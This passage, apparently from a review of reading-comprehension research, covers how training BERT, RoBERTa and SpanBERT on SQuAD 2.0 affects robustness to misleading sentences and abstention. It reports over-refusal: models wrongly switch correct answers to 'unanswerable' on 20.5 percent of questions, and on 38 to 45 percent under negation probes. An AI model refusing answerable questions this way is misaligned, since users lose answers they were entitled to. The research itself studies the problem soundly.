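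The method's weak point is the software that finds the words to compare. Zhou and colleagues read 100 remaining errors and blamed this software or the databases for 71 of them. In 31 of those, the software had failed to treat a phrase such as "15 June 1520" as a single date. Their test left out unanswerable questions, so it does not show how often the method would correctly decline to answer an altered question.

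### Robustness hidden by refusals

SQuAD 2.0's human-written questions provide another way to see what training on unanswerable questions does. Tran, Do and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, trained BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT, a variant of BERT that learns by filling in whole hidden phrases, on either SQuAD 1.1 or SQuAD 2.0. They then added misleading sentences to the passages of answerable questions, much as AddOneSent does. The table gives F1 without and with the added sentence:

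| Model | Trained on SQuAD 1.1 | Trained on SQuAD 2.0 | Trained on SQuAD 2.0, not allowed to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 88.4, 63.8 | 78.4, 55.2 | 88.5, 69.6 |
| RoBERTa | 91.5, 70.5 | 84.8, 58.0 | 91.4, 75.1 |
| SpanBERT | 91.5, 68.6 | 85.8, 58.9 | 91.3, 75.8 |

Training on unanswerable questions made the models refuse to answer too often, but it did not damage their ability to find answers. Every model scored lower after this training, even on unchanged passages, where the drop was 6 to 10 points. When Tran and colleagues removed the no-answer option at test time, the loss on unchanged passages disappeared, and the models did better on misleading passages than models trained on SQuAD 1.1.

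The added sentence led RoBERTa to replace a correct answer with a wrong span on 24.5 percent of questions after training on SQuAD 1.1, but on only 8.0 percent after training on SQuAD 2.0. On another 20.5 percent, the model trained on SQuAD 2.0 wrongly switched from the correct answer to "unanswerable".

Refusing to answer is normally less harmful than giving a false answer, so this is some progress. But forbidding the model to abstain is not a practical remedy, because it works only if you already know that every question has an answer.

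### Does the training carry over?

The gain in robustness extended beyond SQuAD. Tran and colleagues tested the same models on five other datasets, including Natural Questions and NewsQA, again without letting them abstain. On unchanged passages, the models trained on SQuAD 2.0 averaged 53.7 F1, slightly below the 54.5 of those trained on SQuAD 1.1. When a misleading sentence was added, they scored higher, 42.3 to 39.3. HotpotQA was the exception, mainly because SpanBERT's score on it fell from 66.2 to 51.9 even without an added sentence.

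The decision to abstain seems to transfer less well. Tran and colleagues suspected that models trained on SQuAD 2.0 look for the sentence most similar to the question and abstain if something in it doesn't fit, without checking the rest of the passage. To test this, they left the correct answer in the passage and added a sentence that repeated most of the question but put "not" before an adjective. For example, one question asked which choice is typically left independent, and the added sentence mentioned a choice that is "typically left not independent".

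This lowered BERT's F1 from 84.8 to 24.2, RoBERTa's from 78.1 to 21.0 and SpanBERT's from 87.3 to 28.6. The most common error was to switch from the right answer to "unanswerable", which happened on 38 to 45 percent of the questions. Tran and colleagues did not run this test on models trained on SQuAD 1.1, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from training on unanswerable questions. But a model without that training could not have switched to "unanswerable". Training on altered questions also rewards something close to the shortcut, because one conflicting word in those questions is usually enough to make abstaining correct.

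Models also become worse at abstaining when the subject changes. *Do We Know What We Don't Know?* (Sulem, Hay and Roth, 2021) reports that a leading system trained on SQuAD 2.0 did considerably worse on a new set of simple questions about events. In one example, the text is "John was born in New York", and the question changes from "Who was born in New York?" to "Who was born in France?" These texts are much shorter and simpler than SQuAD's paragraphs, so difficult reading is unlikely to explain the drop. More probably, the system had learned to detect unanswerable questions partly from features of SQuAD 2.0 that the new questions lacked.

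Researchers now train large language models in a similar way, with the same trade-off. Tsvilodub and colleagues raised abstention on unanswerable questions by 17.5 points, while accuracy on answerable ones fell by about 3 points. By the same calculation as for BERT, that is a net gain as long as fewer than about 85 percent of the questions have answers. This is a far better trade-off than random name swaps produced in BERT, although the models and tasks are too different for a direct comparison. Some of their alterations may also be easier to notice. If a mathematics problem is missing one of its numbers, the model runs into the gap when it tries to calculate. But a question with the wrong name looks complete, so a model that has learned to spot missing numbers may still answer it.
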